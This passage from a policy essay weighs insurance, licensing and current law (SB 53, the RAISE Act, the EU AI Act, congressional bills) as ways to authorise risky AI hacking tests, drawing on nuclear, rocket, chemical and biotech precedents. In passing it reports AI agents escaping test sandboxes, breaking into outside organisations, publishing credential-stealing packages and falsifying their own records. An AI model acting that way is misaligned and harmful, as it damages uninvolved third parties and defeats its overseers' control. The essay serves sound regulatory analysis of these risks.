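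Money can't repair some harms. A court can award money for a leaked diagnosis but can't make it secret again, and no payment leaves a dead person as well off as before. Nozick treats this as a reason to forbid acts that might kill, because nobody could honestly promise full compensation for a death. Someone who supports liability only for its incentives can still put a price on the risk of death, as governments do when they decide how much to spend on safer roads, but must accept that the payment won't go to the person who died.

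Compulsory insurance is the standard answer to the problem that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm, and most countries already require it of drivers. A small developer would have to buy cover before a test, and the insurer would probably charge more if the sandbox had a route to the internet. No insurer could cover $1 trillion. Nuclear operators have dealt with the same problem through pooled cover and legal limits on what they owe. But if the law required cover, an insurer could stop a test by refusing to sell it, which embedded evaluators and safety advisers inside the companies can't do. The insurer would use that power to protect its own money, so it would focus most on harms that lead to claims and least on those that victims never notice.

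## The view that a public authority must permit the risk, as in hazardous industries

Another view is that a public authority, rather than an insurer, should have the power to stop a test. The authority would answer to the people at risk and decide before the work begins whether to allow it.

A developer can't get the agreement of everyone its test might affect, and it has no standing to decide for them. Officials have a better claim to decide if the exposed people elect them, or if those people's representatives appoint them and can dismiss them. Everyone exposed to the risk then has a share in choosing the officials and a way to remove them if they decide badly.

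A permit isn't consent, since it also binds people who voted against the government that issued it. Defenders can reply that when people share a danger and disagree about it, any decision overrules some of them, and those who lose a vote have at least had the same say as everyone else. Requiring permission in advance may also prevent harm that no payment could repair, and a permit holder can still be strictly liable for any harm that results.

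In *Downwind of the Labs*, the security analyst Rich Mogull (2026) compared Hugging Face to a town downwind of a chemical plant. When a large cloud service fails, the affected customers have chosen to use it. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, everyone directly affected had chosen to install the product. Hugging Face had not chosen to be exposed to OpenAI's tests. Mogull argued that society regulates chemical plants because their fumes drift over people who never signed a contract with the plant.

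Mogull went too far in saying that Hugging Face had no relationship with the company that harmed it, because OpenAI was its customer. But selling to OpenAI did not mean that Hugging Face had agreed to bear the risks of OpenAI's research. Mogull did not call for licences himself, but he predicted that governments would probably step in, and do so clumsily, if AI companies couldn't show that they were in control.

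### Permission before the work starts

An American power company can't build or run a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk*, the licence's conditions cover operating procedures and the regular testing and maintenance of equipment.

Anyone who launches a rocket from US territory, and any American who launches one elsewhere, needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as the insurance site PolicyRisk explains. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) provides for separate reviews of the payload, safety and environmental effects. Under the current rule, eCFR's *Safety criteria*, an operator may rely on physical containment, but it must show that the rocket doesn't have enough energy to carry any hazard outside an area cleared of people, even if something goes wrong. In an AI test, the equivalent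 would be proof that the agents have no route to the internet. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have given that proof, because OpenAI's package store was connected to the internet and Anthropic's test machines were online.

In Britain, the operator of a large chemical site must submit a safety report and wait for the regulators' conclusions before starting work. It also needs the local planning authority's consent to store dangerous quantities of chemicals. The report must show that the operator has taken "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, explained in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, how its inspectors judged this.

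American laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government. Guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) cover recombinant DNA research, which joins DNA from different organisms, and require stricter containment for more dangerous experiments.

California permits self-driving vehicles in stages. A company must begin by testing with a human safety driver. To reach the next phase, it must log 50,000 test miles with light vehicles or 500,000 with heavy trucks, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the state's April 2026 rules also put more weight on safety cases.

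### How much risk the limits allow

The launch rule sets the clearest numerical limits. For each launch, the expected number of casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the general public may not exceed 0.0001, and no member of the public may face more than a one in a million chance of becoming a casualty. The limits are looser for workers at neighbouring launch sites, at 0.0002 expected casualties for the group and a one in 100,000 chance for each person.

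The group and individual limits protect against different wrongs. McCarthy's river polluter, who exposed each person to a one in a million risk, would have met the individual limit, but his one expected death would have been 10,000 times the collective limit. A hermit who alone faced a one in 20,000 risk would add little to the collective total, but her own risk would be 50 times the individual limit. Together, the limits stop an operator from spreading a large danger across many people or concentrating it on one.

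Suppose that American companies made 200 launches a year, each exactly at the collective limit. The expected toll would be

200 × 1/10,000 = 0.02 casualties a year,

or one every 50 years. But the risk to one person can add up much faster. A resident who faced the maximum individual risk in 100 launches a year would have about a one in 10,000 chance of death or serious injury each year. A limit on each launch says nothing about how many launches there may be.

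The British limits avoid this problem because they apply to a whole year. According to a table by the consultancy Risktec, the maximum tolerable risk of death is one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 for the public. A risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable for both. HSE based the workers' limit on the risks that high-risk groups in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing already faced. The limit therefore reflects the level of risk that society already tolerated, which may have been too high.

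If a risk falls between the upper and lower limits, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's guidance reduces this to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator can cite cost as a reason for not doing more only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

If a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a one in 20,000 yearly risk of death, a safety system that halves the risk would save 0.025 lives a year. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is worth about £41,250 a year. Under Learned Hand's test of negligence, the operator needn't spend more than that. HSE's guidance mentions a suggestion that the cost might have to reach ten times the benefit before an operator could refuse to install the system, which would raise the figure to £412,500. HSE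 deliberately favours safety, and does so more strongly as the risk approaches the intolerable level.

The American nuclear safety goals compare the risks from a reactor with the dangers of ordinary life. For an average person near a plant, the NRC wants the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident to be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill five in 10,000 people a year, the limit for reactor accidents would be one in two million a year. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should also be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The goals date from a 1986 policy statement, which the NRC later noted "was not a regulation", though it influenced later rules.

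Neither California's car rules nor the NIH's guidelines rest on a number of this kind. They rely on staged testing and levels of containment.

### Inspection, reporting and insurance

The NRC keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. HSE's inspectors decide as a team whether a chemical operator has done enough. The FAA inspects launch companies and requires each to appoint a safety official who can examine every part of the operation. This official reports directly to the mission director, who must address all the official's concerns and gives the final approval. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles the safety official, but no outside regulator checks that the chief executive has listened to it.

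After a flight, a launch company must look for anomalies in the data and deal with any that threaten public safety before it flies again. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July without understanding the notes its agents had been leaving. A similar rule would probably have forbidden that.

Operators of American reactors must report a declared emergency to the NRC within an hour. Self-driving car companies in California must report collisions, system failures, hard braking and the miles they drive, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Reporting rules can change how companies behave. California used to ask how often the self-driving system disengaged, and critics pointed out that a company could improve its score by letting the system stay engaged in more dangerous conditions. An AI developer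 that had to report every alarm from its monitors could similarly make the monitors less sensitive.

Rocket companies must insure against the "maximum probable loss", which the FAA calculates before launch. PolicyRisk gives a typical range of $100 million to $500 million. Above the insured amount, the federal government may pay claims up to a ceiling if Congress provides the money. Reactor owners share a pool that brings their total cover to about $16 billion. California requires $5 million of cover for testing a self-driving car. For deployment, a draft rule from the California DMV (2025) would accept insurance, a surety bond or proof that the company can pay claims itself.

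The public usually has less influence than the word "permission" might suggest. People living near a proposed reactor can ask to take part in a hearing. Rocket companies must announce where debris from a normal flight could land, but neighbours can't veto the launch. When HSE consulted on its general approach, it received just over 150 responses, many on behalf of several people or organisations, according to its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

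| Activity | Prior permission | Limit on public risk | Inspector | Reporting | Financial cover | Public's say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | NRC licence | Goal of at most 0.1% of other accident and cancer death risks | NRC staff at each plant | Emergencies within an hour | About $16 billion, pooled | Licensing hearings |
| US rocket launches | FAA licence | Per launch: 1 in 10,000 expected casualties; 1 in a million for each person | FAA; company safety official | Accidents, to the FAA | Maximum probable loss | Comments on environmental reviews; notice of debris areas |
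| UK chemical plants | Safety report and planning consent | 1 in 10,000 a year for each person, and lower where practicable | HSE and an environmental regulator | Major accidents | No amount in the major-accident rules | Planning consultation; safety information for neighbours |
| US gene and pathogen research | Review by a biosafety committee; federal registration for dangerous pathogens | Containment levels | Federal inspectors; in Cambridge, a city committee | Releases; in Cambridge, unusual illnesses among staff | No general requirement | Community members on committees |
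| Self-driving cars in California | State permit | Staged testing | State motor vehicle department | Collisions and system failures | $5 million for testing | Comments on draft rules |
| OpenAI's tests, summer 2026 | The company's own approval | The company's own thresholds | Company staff; METR and Redwood afterwards | Services Australia heard after twelve weeks | No dedicated fund known | None |

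### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the public had an unusually large say over recombinant DNA research. Biologists themselves had warned of the risks, and in 1974 a group of them asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments. One fear was that altered bacteria might escape and spread new diseases. In June 1976 the NIH published its first guidelines, which set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. Harvard was planning a laboratory for work at P3, the second-highest level.

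The city council held two crowded hearings that summer. On 7 July it voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and for a review board. The council later extended the moratorium by another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

A letter from the City of Cambridge (1976) explains how the city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board. He rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones in dispute and few of them had an open mind. He mentioned the problems that could arise if scientists with an interest in the experiments controlled them. He instead appointed eight residents, including two doctors, a nurse,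 a structural engineer, a former mayor and the secretary of a hospital's board. The board could hire scientific advisers.

The board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH's guidelines with extra conditions. The council agreed by nine votes to none on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) created a committee to review every proposal and visit laboratories. Each institution's own safety committee had to include a community member with no other tie to the institution. Laboratories had to monitor their workers for escaped organisms and report unusual illnesses. Violators could be fined $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The ordinance banned the most dangerous experiments.

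Time's *Doomsday* called these standards only slightly stricter than the NIH's. But the NIH's guidelines were binding on institutions that took its money, while the ordinance covered all such research in the city, including by private companies. When the council amended the rules in 1981, Councillor Sandra Graham said that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

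The case is good evidence that ordinary people can judge a technical risk. The biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson disagreed about the research, but both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them (*DNA Eventually*). The case also shows that asking the public does not always end in refusal.

The Cambridge case is weaker as an example of local *consent*. The moratorium passed by a single vote, and the people on the losing side had to obey it. Residents didn't choose the board. A manager employed by their elected council appointed it. The city had a right to decide what risks its own people would run, but a microbe that escaped from Harvard could also have reached neighbouring Somerville, whose residents had no vote in Cambridge.

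### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She had no part in the test. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, set out the causes in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

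The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber hadn't designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. The company had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and relied on the employee in the driver's seat to react, but the employee was looking at her phone. Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, and it rarely used its driver-facing cameras to check whether drivers were watching the road.

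The investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors they listed were Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes the board's chairman as saying that Uber "did not make safety the top priority".

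Uber had sent cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit. Arizona didn't require an application. Its governor had created an oversight committee that met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. A member told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws "stifled innovation". The state had collected no safety information from the companies, although Uber's cars had already been in other crashes.

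This case is a problem for the view that permission from an answerable body is enough. Arizona's elected governor had permitted the tests, but the state never examined Uber's test to decide whether the danger to people like Herzberg was acceptable. It gave everyone permission in advance, which left that decision to Uber. Public permission can answer the objection to self-authorisation only if officials examine the particular activity and are prepared to refuse it.

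It is less certain that a permit would have saved Herzberg. Uber already banned its drivers from using their phones, so another written rule might have changed nothing. The NTSB also acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively studied whether state rules made testing safer. But an official who asked about driver supervision might have discovered that Uber did very little of it.

Pennsylvania's experience suggests that such questions are useful. After the crash, the state began to review applications, and it required more documents or explanations from all six applicants before granting a permit. Uber, one of the six, resumed testing there with two employees in each car and a top speed of 25 miles an hour, whereas its car in Tempe had carried one employee and was going 45.

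Applying in Pennsylvania was voluntary, and every company testing there applied. Federal safety reports were also voluntary, but by November 2019 only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California. The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, asked Arizona to require applications and have experts review them. Arizona had not changed its rules when the NTSB published its findings, twenty months after Herzberg's death.

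### No site, no statistics and no unit of harm

A regulator can use a map to find the people a chemical plant might harm, but not those who might be harmed by an AI agent that picks its targets during the run. Rockets also travel, so the FAA asks where their debris could land. If the agent's machine has a route to the internet, the equivalent zone includes every connected system. This is a reason to insist on disconnected machines rather than give up on permits.

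The lack of a site weakens even more the claim that the authority answers to the people at risk. Services Australia's managers, for example, can't vote an American regulator out. A 1972 treaty partly remedies this problem for spaceflight. It requires the launching country to pay for damage that its space objects do on the ground in another country, but it gives foreigners no say in the launch.

There may also be too many sites for any authority to review. Mogull compares every organisation running agents with passwords and network access to one with its own small chemical plant. The chemical rules apply only above certain quantities, and an AI authority might similarly start with only hacking tests run without safeguards. But it would then have missed the agent that got into Medicare's portal while answering a question about medical spending.

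The lack of failure statistics is a more serious problem. Reactor accidents are also rare, but engineers can estimate their probability from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Unlike a valve, an AI agent may search for a fault that would let it escape. Past tests are a poor guide to that risk because a new model can find routes that the last one missed.

Defenders reply that governments have regulated other activities before they had good statistics. In 1911, eight years after the Wright brothers' first flight, Britain passed a law to protect people on the ground from aircraft. The United States began requiring licences for pilots and aircraft in 1926. Cambridge regulated recombinant DNA when no accidents were known. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* states that HSE's categories apply to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable".

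Regulators have several ways to proceed without a reliable probability. HSE expects operators to follow good practice regardless of their own risk estimates. One option in the launch rule is to assume that a foreseeable failure *has* happened and limit the expected number of resulting casualties to 0.001. A regulator could likewise ask what an AI agent could reach if its sandbox failed. California's staged permits depend very little on statistics about fatal crashes. American drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so an equally dangerous self-driving car would be expected to kill only 0.0006 people in 50,000 test miles. Covering that distance without a death is therefore almost no evidence that the car is safer than a human driver, though the testing may reveal cruder faults.

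The historical examples are less helpful than they look. By 1926, American officials had more than two decades of crashes to learn from. With recombinant DNA, the fears turned out to be exaggerated. Laboratories made millions of altered organisms over the following decade without any demonstrated harm, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines. A critic could say that Cambridge delayed harmless research for months, though that seems a small loss given what anyone knew in 1976. AI tests differ in that the first break-ins have already happened.

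The third gap is in which harms are counted. If an authority counted only deaths and injuries, as the launch limits on risk to people do, every known AI test of 2026 would pass. The older fields also leave out some harms. The NRC (1998) admitted that its safety goals omitted contaminated land, which Chernobyl had shown could be one of the main effects of an accident. The launch rule does go beyond deaths and injuries by limiting the chance of disabling a critical asset to one in 1,000.

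An authority could count break-ins, but it would have to decide what a single test is. If it borrowed the figure of one in 10,000 and applied it to each run, Anthropic would have been allowed 14 break-ins in its 141,006 runs. The company knew of six, so it would have passed, even though Claude had entered three organisations' systems. A developer could also get a larger allowance by adding harmless runs. A limit per year or per programme of tests would be harder to manipulate.

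### Regulators that are too friendly or too slow

Even a well-designed permit system can fail if regulators come to serve the companies they oversee, a problem known as *capture*. The law sometimes makes this more likely by having a regulator promote the industry too. The FAA must protect the public from rockets, but it is also responsible for "encouraging, facilitating, and promoting" commercial launches. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. A related danger is that a government may run the same kind of tests it licenses. The UK AI Security Institute's own tests reached strangers on GitHub. A government that both runs and licenses such tests would need to give the two jobs to different bodies.

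Regulatory capture is harder to avoid in AI because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. In Cambridge, Sullivan dealt with the problem of expertise by having residents judge and scientists advise, but his board had the advantage of being able to start from the NIH's detailed guidelines.

The other common objection is that permits take too long. OpenAI decided, based on a few days of tests, that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. If a regulator had needed months to approve those tests, everyone, including outsiders, would have learned of the danger later. An authority can reduce the delay by approving a programme instead of each run, much as one FAA licence can cover many launches. It could also exempt tests on machines with no internet connection, so that developers would have a safe way to begin at once. If problems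 arise, it can restrict an activity without stopping it entirely. California, for example, can now limit the size of a driverless-car company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. Local officials can also keep the cars out of an area during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*.

Strict rules in one place may send the work elsewhere. CCJ reported that California had lost considerable ground in driverless trucking to Texas and Arizona, which already had rules for testing and deployment. Uber had to truck its cars from California to Arizona, but an AI developer can rent computers in another country without moving anything. An agent that escapes from those computers can reach the same servers as one that escapes from computers at home.

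## Who must approve a risky AI experiment under present law

None of the AI laws that California, New York and the European Union had adopted by December 2026 requires a developer to get outside approval before running a hacking test on an unreleased model. The laws mostly require developers to publish safety rules and report certain risks and accidents to officials. An AI company in California may run the test and cover the risk in its next quarterly summary to the state, whereas a rocket company must wait for a licence before it launches.

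### California

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

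The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This improves on simply letting companies authorise themselves, because a company now risks a penalty if it ignores its own rules. It can still change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but three of the four kinds involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth is a model using deception to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

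OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records in July, so the fourth kind might have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Institute for Law and AI objects that no developer can confidently judge whether the condition about catastrophic risk is met. It wants developers to report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, even if it causes no harm.

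A report to the state would have done little to help Hugging Face. California's public records law doesn't apply to these reports, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to warn the victims. From 2027 the public will get an annual summary without names.

California cities can't require approval themselves, because SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, therefore couldn't pass an ordinance like the one Cambridge passed in 1977.

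Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. It requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. But under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire one to develop or operate a model. A company that gets an audit can cite it in court if sued over harm, though the audit won't decide the case. The company may pay its auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

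A companion law requires auditors to register with the state. The two laws still allow a developer to assess itself, although the companion law's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that may lead to stronger rules. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the order brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the ideas of placing verifiers inside AI companies and requiring a government-checked "kill switch".

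### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments also postponed enforcement. Every three months, large developers will have to send a new state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

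Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. It does not appear to require a licence, since *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October opinion piece in Common Dreams, criticised the United States for having no licensing for frontier AI and no legal authority to halt a dangerous activity in advance.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Legislators defined "serious incident" for finished AI systems, before they added rules on models. The definition covers deaths and serious injuries, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI points out that "property"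 here seems to mean physical objects, so a theft of data might not count.

The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI has signed, both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court. OpenAI told the AI Office about Hugging Face. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords and keys.

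The Act's coverage of internal experiments is uncertain, because it essentially applies to models on the European market. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. The other model involved, GPT‑5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, and LawAI thinks this is the more natural reason for the report. If so, an identical attack by the prototype alone might have created no duty to report to the AI Office.

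The Act does contain a procedure for approving tests in advance, but it covers different products. A company that wants to try out certain high-risk systems on real people before selling them, such as software that ranks job applicants, needs a national authority to approve its plan and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law provides otherwise. A sealed hacking test falls outside this procedure because nobody intends it to involve real people. European law therefore gives more protection to people a company chooses as test subjects than to people its test affects by accident.

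| Law | Experiments inside companies | What a developer must do | Permission before a hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered, but only for catastrophic risks | Publish and follow a framework; send risk summaries; report some incidents | Not required |
| California, SB 813 | An auditor could examine them | Nothing; audits are voluntary | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Covered, but only for catastrophic risks | Publish a framework; send risk summaries; report some incidents | Not required |
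| EU AI Act and code of practice | Uncertain for models not on the market | Test models; report serious incidents | Not required |

### Rules that begin at release

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described "an enormous blind spot" in AI policy. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026), she wrote that the White House had, in effect, begun to require safety tests before companies widely released their most advanced models. But companies use those models internally first, and the July attack happened at that stage. In October, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, made the same criticism in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), arguing that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced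 models "behind closed doors".

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared the attack to a new aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight. The comparison fits well, since countries regulate a plane's test flights before any airline buys it.

The criticism is right about California's main public document, the transparency report. A developer must publish one only when it deploys a model, and lending the model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as deployment, so OpenAI's prototype would not have needed one. The criticism is less fair to the quarterly summaries, which do cover internal use. But LawAI notes that developers have to summarise only the assessments they choose to make, so a company can keep information from the state by assessing its models less carefully.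 Under the Commission's reading of the AI Act, OpenAI probably was required to alert a government, contrary to Toner's further claim that no existing policy would have required this.

Toner's first proposal is to run the usual pre-release tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on a company's best models. Later, governments could place resident examiners inside AI companies, as they do in major banks. Officials would learn much sooner what the models could do. However, the tests that reached outsiders in July were capability tests with the safeguards off. A law that required more of these tests, without requiring that they run on disconnected machines, could increase the danger to outsiders.

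### The case against prior approval

Approving a programme of tests instead of each run would answer much of opponents' complaint that permits would delay urgent tests. But a model changes during training, so an approval based on its abilities in March may be out of date by May. An approval based on how the model is contained would last longer. If the machine isn't connected to the internet, the regulator needn't reconsider the approval each time the model improves, though a much more capable model might find a way out that nobody had thought of.

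Secrecy is harder to deal with, because an application would have to describe what an unreleased model can do and where its sandbox might fail, which criminals and rivals would like to know. The regulator would therefore keep the file confidential, but then the people at risk couldn't read the reasons for a decision made on their behalf and would struggle to hold anyone to account. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, reported in August that the Trump administration had just refused to publish its framework for frontier AI. In *Locked Down*, he fears that control will pass to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing its decisions and conditions while withholding the technical details, as nuclear regulators do with plants' security plans.

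Officials may also know too little to judge a risky experiment. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at Marks & Clerk, said governments lack developers' technical expertise and knowledge of what is happening inside the models. She called this "an imbalance of power", but it could equally be a reason for governments to hire experts. Expertise is not sufficient either, since the UK AI Security Institute has such experts and its agents still reached strangers.

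Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues more broadly against licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He doubts that one licensing body could handle every risk of a general-purpose technology, expects the industry and its opponents to put political pressure on it, and thinks a licensing regime would concentrate too much power. His argument is convincing against a licence for every advanced model, which would let officials decide what the whole economy may use. It is much weaker against a permit for hacking tests with the safeguards off, because officials would mainly have to judge whether a network is isolated, which security engineers already do. Ball would rather have private firms verify developers' safety claims, but these verifiers, like embedded evaluators, could stop a test only if developers had to obey them.

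### The White House accord

On 29 September six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The Associated Press, which called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The commitment is voluntary and unenforceable. Lawyers at WilmerHale wrote in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* that the White House meeting endorsed industry self-regulation over government oversight.

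The accord leaves each company to decide which experiments to run, how much risk to accept and whether to stop when the auditor objects. A company that violates the accord breaks no law, though it may be embarrassed and might lose favour with the president.

OpenAI's procedures in November show what the companies still decide for themselves. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and release to others, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. By that description, hacking tests in the research stage come before the first required review. OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, so even that internal check seems optional.

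### Bills in Congress

No present American law on AI lets officials stop work inside a company, but several bills in Congress would. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. That month, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would welcome safety requirements for the leading laboratories.

Republican Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act has supporters in both parties. It would require developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's "development, deployment, or internal use" if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*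 (2026).

That would give the Secretary power over unreleased models, but a developer could still begin an experiment without a permit. To intervene, the Secretary would have to discover the danger and show that it was imminent. The threshold would also be high if the bill kept the definition from the June draft it was based on. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft used the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53. OpenAI's July tests would probably not have met that threshold. The draft's other main check was an audit every six months by licensed auditors with full access to a company's records, staff and systems.

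Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The blocking power appears to concern releases, so Toner's criticism would apply to it too.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. One of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's prototype showed in July. Others include speeding up AI research and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. The bill would protect outsiders more than the other proposals, but it would also stop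 work that puts no one's server at risk.

Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would punish AI company employees who disable technical safeguards. Evaluators routinely disable safeguards to find out what a model can do. Unless the bill exempted properly contained tests, it could make it a crime to measure dangerous abilities. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Two other bills would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack, which would help victims who can't show that any human intended a break-in.

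Some of these proposals would also remove state rules. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. Representative Lori Trahan's office told reporters that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become a federal matter. In December 2025, President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes that move as unpopular in both parties. If Congress overrode the state laws and then let its replacement expire, outsiders could have less protection than they do now.

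Crowell & Moring's survey, published on 18 November, still treated all these bills as proposals. Democrats will control Congress from January, but the firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because the president is a Republican.

### Whether a public tester has more authority

Under British law, officials need legal authority to interfere with someone's property, just as anyone else does. This applies to the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government. Its ministers answer to an elected Parliament and it doesn't profit from the models it tests, which are good reasons to trust its motives but don't give it that authority. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), the king's messengers broke into a writer's house and took his papers on a minister's warrant. The court held them liable because no law allowed the minister to issue it.

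Parliament has since passed the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets intelligence agencies, the police and certain other bodies get a warrant to enter a computer without its owner's consent. Whoever issues the warrant must find the intrusion necessary and proportionate, and an independent judicial commissioner must normally approve the warrant. The AI Security Institute cannot apply for one. Neither it nor OpenAI intended its agents to attack anyone, so neither would have had a reason to seek a warrant.

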